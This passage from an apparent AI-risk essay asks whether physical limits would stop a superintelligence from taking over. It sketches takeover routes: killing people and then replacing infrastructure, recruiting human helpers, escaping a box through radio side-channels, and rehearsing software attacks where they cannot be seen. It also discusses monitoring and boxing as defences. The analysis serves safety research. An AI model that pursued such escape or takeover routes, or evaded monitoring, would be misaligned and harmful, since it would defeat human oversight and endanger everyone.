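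Given these arguments, the general case for AI risk largely doesn't depend on assemblers. But one commenter on titotal's post pointed out that assemblers are needed for a more specific story, in which an AI kills everybody without warning or visible preparation and then carries on by itself. The AI would need to replace the mines, chip factories and power stations that people run. A germ or a fleet of drones could kill people, but neither would repair a power station afterwards. Self-copying factories would quickly provide the replacements.

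Yudkowsky's original claim is close to this stronger story. *AGI Ruin* asserts that a sufficiently capable AI would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure", and offers nanotechnology as the example. If nanotechnology is out of reach, the AI might still win by using robots, or by persuading people to keep working for it. The danger could then be just as serious, but it would probably develop more slowly and more visibly, because robots take time to build in large numbers and someone might notice the factories.

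Kokotajlo adds that if a million superintelligences needed ten years or more to develop nanotechnology, they would probably find a better way to take over first. In that case, the difficulty of nanotechnology would offer little protection against a takeover, though nanotechnology would also be a poor example of how one might happen.

### Limits on outcomes and limits on methods

The most reliable limits rule out an outcome no matter how anyone tries to bring it about. One of titotal's critics gave the example of an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth, which a physicist can rule out without knowing anything about the AI's plans. The kinetic energy of the Moon's orbit around the Earth is about 4 × 10²⁸ joules, as much as the Earth receives from the sun in 7,000 years. An AI confined to the Earth has no quick way to stop the Moon when it has that much energy.

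Other limits of this kind are real but too loose to help. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth's surface, so nobody can coordinate an attack across the planet by signal faster than that. Machines everywhere could still act within the same second, and machines with clocks could start at a prearranged time.

A limit on a method is much easier to get around. Suppose an AI wants to open a lock whose password is ten random lower-case letters and digits. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, and each yes-or-no clue can at best halve them, so the AI needs about 52 perfect clues to be sure of the password. If it has only an unrelated conversation with an employee to go on, no amount of intelligence will let it work out the password. titotal used a similar example to show that some tasks are beyond any mind. A commenter replied that computer systems are full of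 bugs, so the AI might open the lock without the password.

The same thing happens in cryptography. A mathematician can prove, under stated assumptions, that nobody who sees only the encrypted messages can feasibly recover the key. An attacker may still recover it by measuring how long the computer takes to encrypt each message. The proof is still correct, because it covers only attackers who can't take such measurements.

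Scientists can also mistake a limit on a method for a limit on an outcome, as Smalley did in his fat fingers argument. Many physicists once expected that no material would carry electricity without resistance above about 30 K (−243 °C). Their estimates assumed that vibrations in the crystal bound the electrons into pairs. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that did so at 93 K, apparently by a different mechanism.

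### Software, biology and persuasion

Physics places very loose limits on some things an AI might do. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing a terabyte at room temperature is only about 24 billionths of a joule. Real computers use vastly more, but the energy required still doesn't prevent an intruder from copying a file or changing a password. A computer's security depends on the quality of its software and the care of the people who run it. A program with no exploitable bug would be a real obstacle even to a superintelligence, if the hardware and the users offered no other way in.

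Biology already contains what nanotechnology would have to invent. Bacteria copy themselves, and natural diseases spread and kill, so physics permits such things. More than two billion years ago, microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many organisms living then. But this took a very long time, and one commenter doubted that anyone could engineer bacteria that both avoid detection and act reliably at a chosen time. These objections concern whether a plan is workable and reachable.

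The third example is exceptionally persuasive people. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues that AI could persuade at least as well as they do. One of them is the negotiator Chris Voss, who talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the telephone. His case shows that words alone can sometimes change a dangerous person's mind within hours. It does not show that they would work on everyone, since robbers trapped by the police already have good reasons to surrender, and the essay's examples were chosen because they succeeded.

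Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *T* days, it reaches size *E* after *T* log₂(*E*/*e*) days. With a doubling time of two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only 20 days. After about ten days, current weather simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the usual climate. Some uncertainty always remains, partly because of quantum effects, so no superintelligence could forecast the weather arbitrarily far ahead.

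Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but nobody has established how far chaos shapes the behaviour of a whole person. Even if its effect is strong, a persuader can listen to each answer and adjust, without predicting the conversation in advance. An AI could also approach many people. If it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting each person, it would have a 99 per cent chance of recruiting at least one out of 5,000. Chaos would therefore be much less of an obstacle to finding one willing helper than to controlling a chosen person precisely for years. However, thousands of people would have heard the AI's offer and could report it.

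A superintelligence can outperform humans in a domain without doing anything bizarre. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers an AI asked to make paperclips. It would probably choose cheap metal, buy good equipment and build near its energy supply, as a human manager would, only faster and more efficiently. That seems right for a well-understood business, but it is less convincing for breaking into computers, where a single overlooked detail can make a strange plan work.

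### Whether our physics is complete

All these limits depend on present physics being correct in the relevant areas. Physicists know their theories are incomplete. They have no agreed theory of gravity at the smallest scales, and most matter in the universe seems to be of an unidentified kind. A superintelligence might therefore discover laws that nobody has imagined.

Any new law of physics would have to be consistent with the results of past experiments. Theory and experiment agree on the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. An unknown force strong enough to rearrange ordinary atoms would very probably have shown up already. New physics is more likely to matter at enormous energies or over enormous distances, which would make it difficult to use in a laboratory.

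Unexpected uses of known physical laws are a bigger concern than anti-gravity for anyone estimating the limits of a superintelligence. Physicists already had the right quantum-mechanical equation before high-temperature superconductors were discovered, but they failed to foresee how certain ceramics would behave because nobody could solve it for so many electrons.

The other reply, which Yampolskiy quotes, comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. A civilisation spreading at half the speed of light could cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If faster-than-light travel were possible, civilisations from far more distant galaxies could also have arrived by now, and their absence would be even harder to explain. That absence is therefore some evidence that even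 the most advanced agents cannot travel faster than light.

The evidence is weak, because there may be no other civilisations, or they may not want to spread. It also applies only to abilities whose effects would be visible across space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers might notice that, but they would not see a new way of breaking into computers.

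### What a defender can infer

A defender who learns that some technology cannot work should first find out why. One of titotal's critics usefully distinguished between physical arguments and histories of failed human attempts. A physical argument, such as one showing that a small machine could not store enough energy for the reactions it needs, applies to a superintelligence as much as to a chemist. A history of failed attempts applies much less directly, because a superintelligence might notice something in the old data or try an approach nobody has considered.

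The defender can stop preparing for an outcome if the argument rules it out, but if the argument rules out only one method, the defender can stop watching for that method and must still consider other ways to reach the same outcome. Ruling out methods one at a time proves that an AI is safe only if the list of methods is complete, and in a rich domain nobody can know that it is.

Limits on an attacker's methods can still help defenders by forcing the attacker to take a slower route. titotal argues that an AI unable to calculate everything in advance would need experiments, which take time, allow mistakes and may attract attention. If each experiment had an independent 2 per cent chance of alerting somebody, the chance of discovery would be 18 per cent over ten experiments and 87 per cent over a hundred. A defender can raise these chances by monitoring laboratories and orders for unusual materials.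 Such monitoring would do little against an attack made entirely of software, which an AI could rehearse on its own computers.

Defenders can also look for things that many different plans need. An AI that runs on chips needs electricity and replacement parts, whatever it intends to do. It depends on people for these until it has machines that can maintain the whole supply chain. If nanotechnology is hard, that dependence will probably last longer, and defenders will have more time to notice preparations to end it, such as a rapid expansion of robot factories under AI control. They still could not assume that an AI would wait until it no longer needed people, because it might gain control while people kept the electricity on.

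Another approach is to make the AI's domain smaller. An AI that can send only a yes or a no, to a checker who already knows which answers are acceptable, has far fewer options than one that can hold long conversations or use the internet. Such a box could still fail if the AI has another channel to the outside, such as radio signals from its circuits. Writers on cognitive uncontainability have asked whether, under the best conditions, anyone could reasonably be closer to 20 or to 80 per cent confident that such a box had contained an AI.

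Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. His proof covers only the prediction of an AI's exact actions, so it does not establish that complete safety is impossible. A defender may need to know only that an AI cannot bring about certain outcomes.
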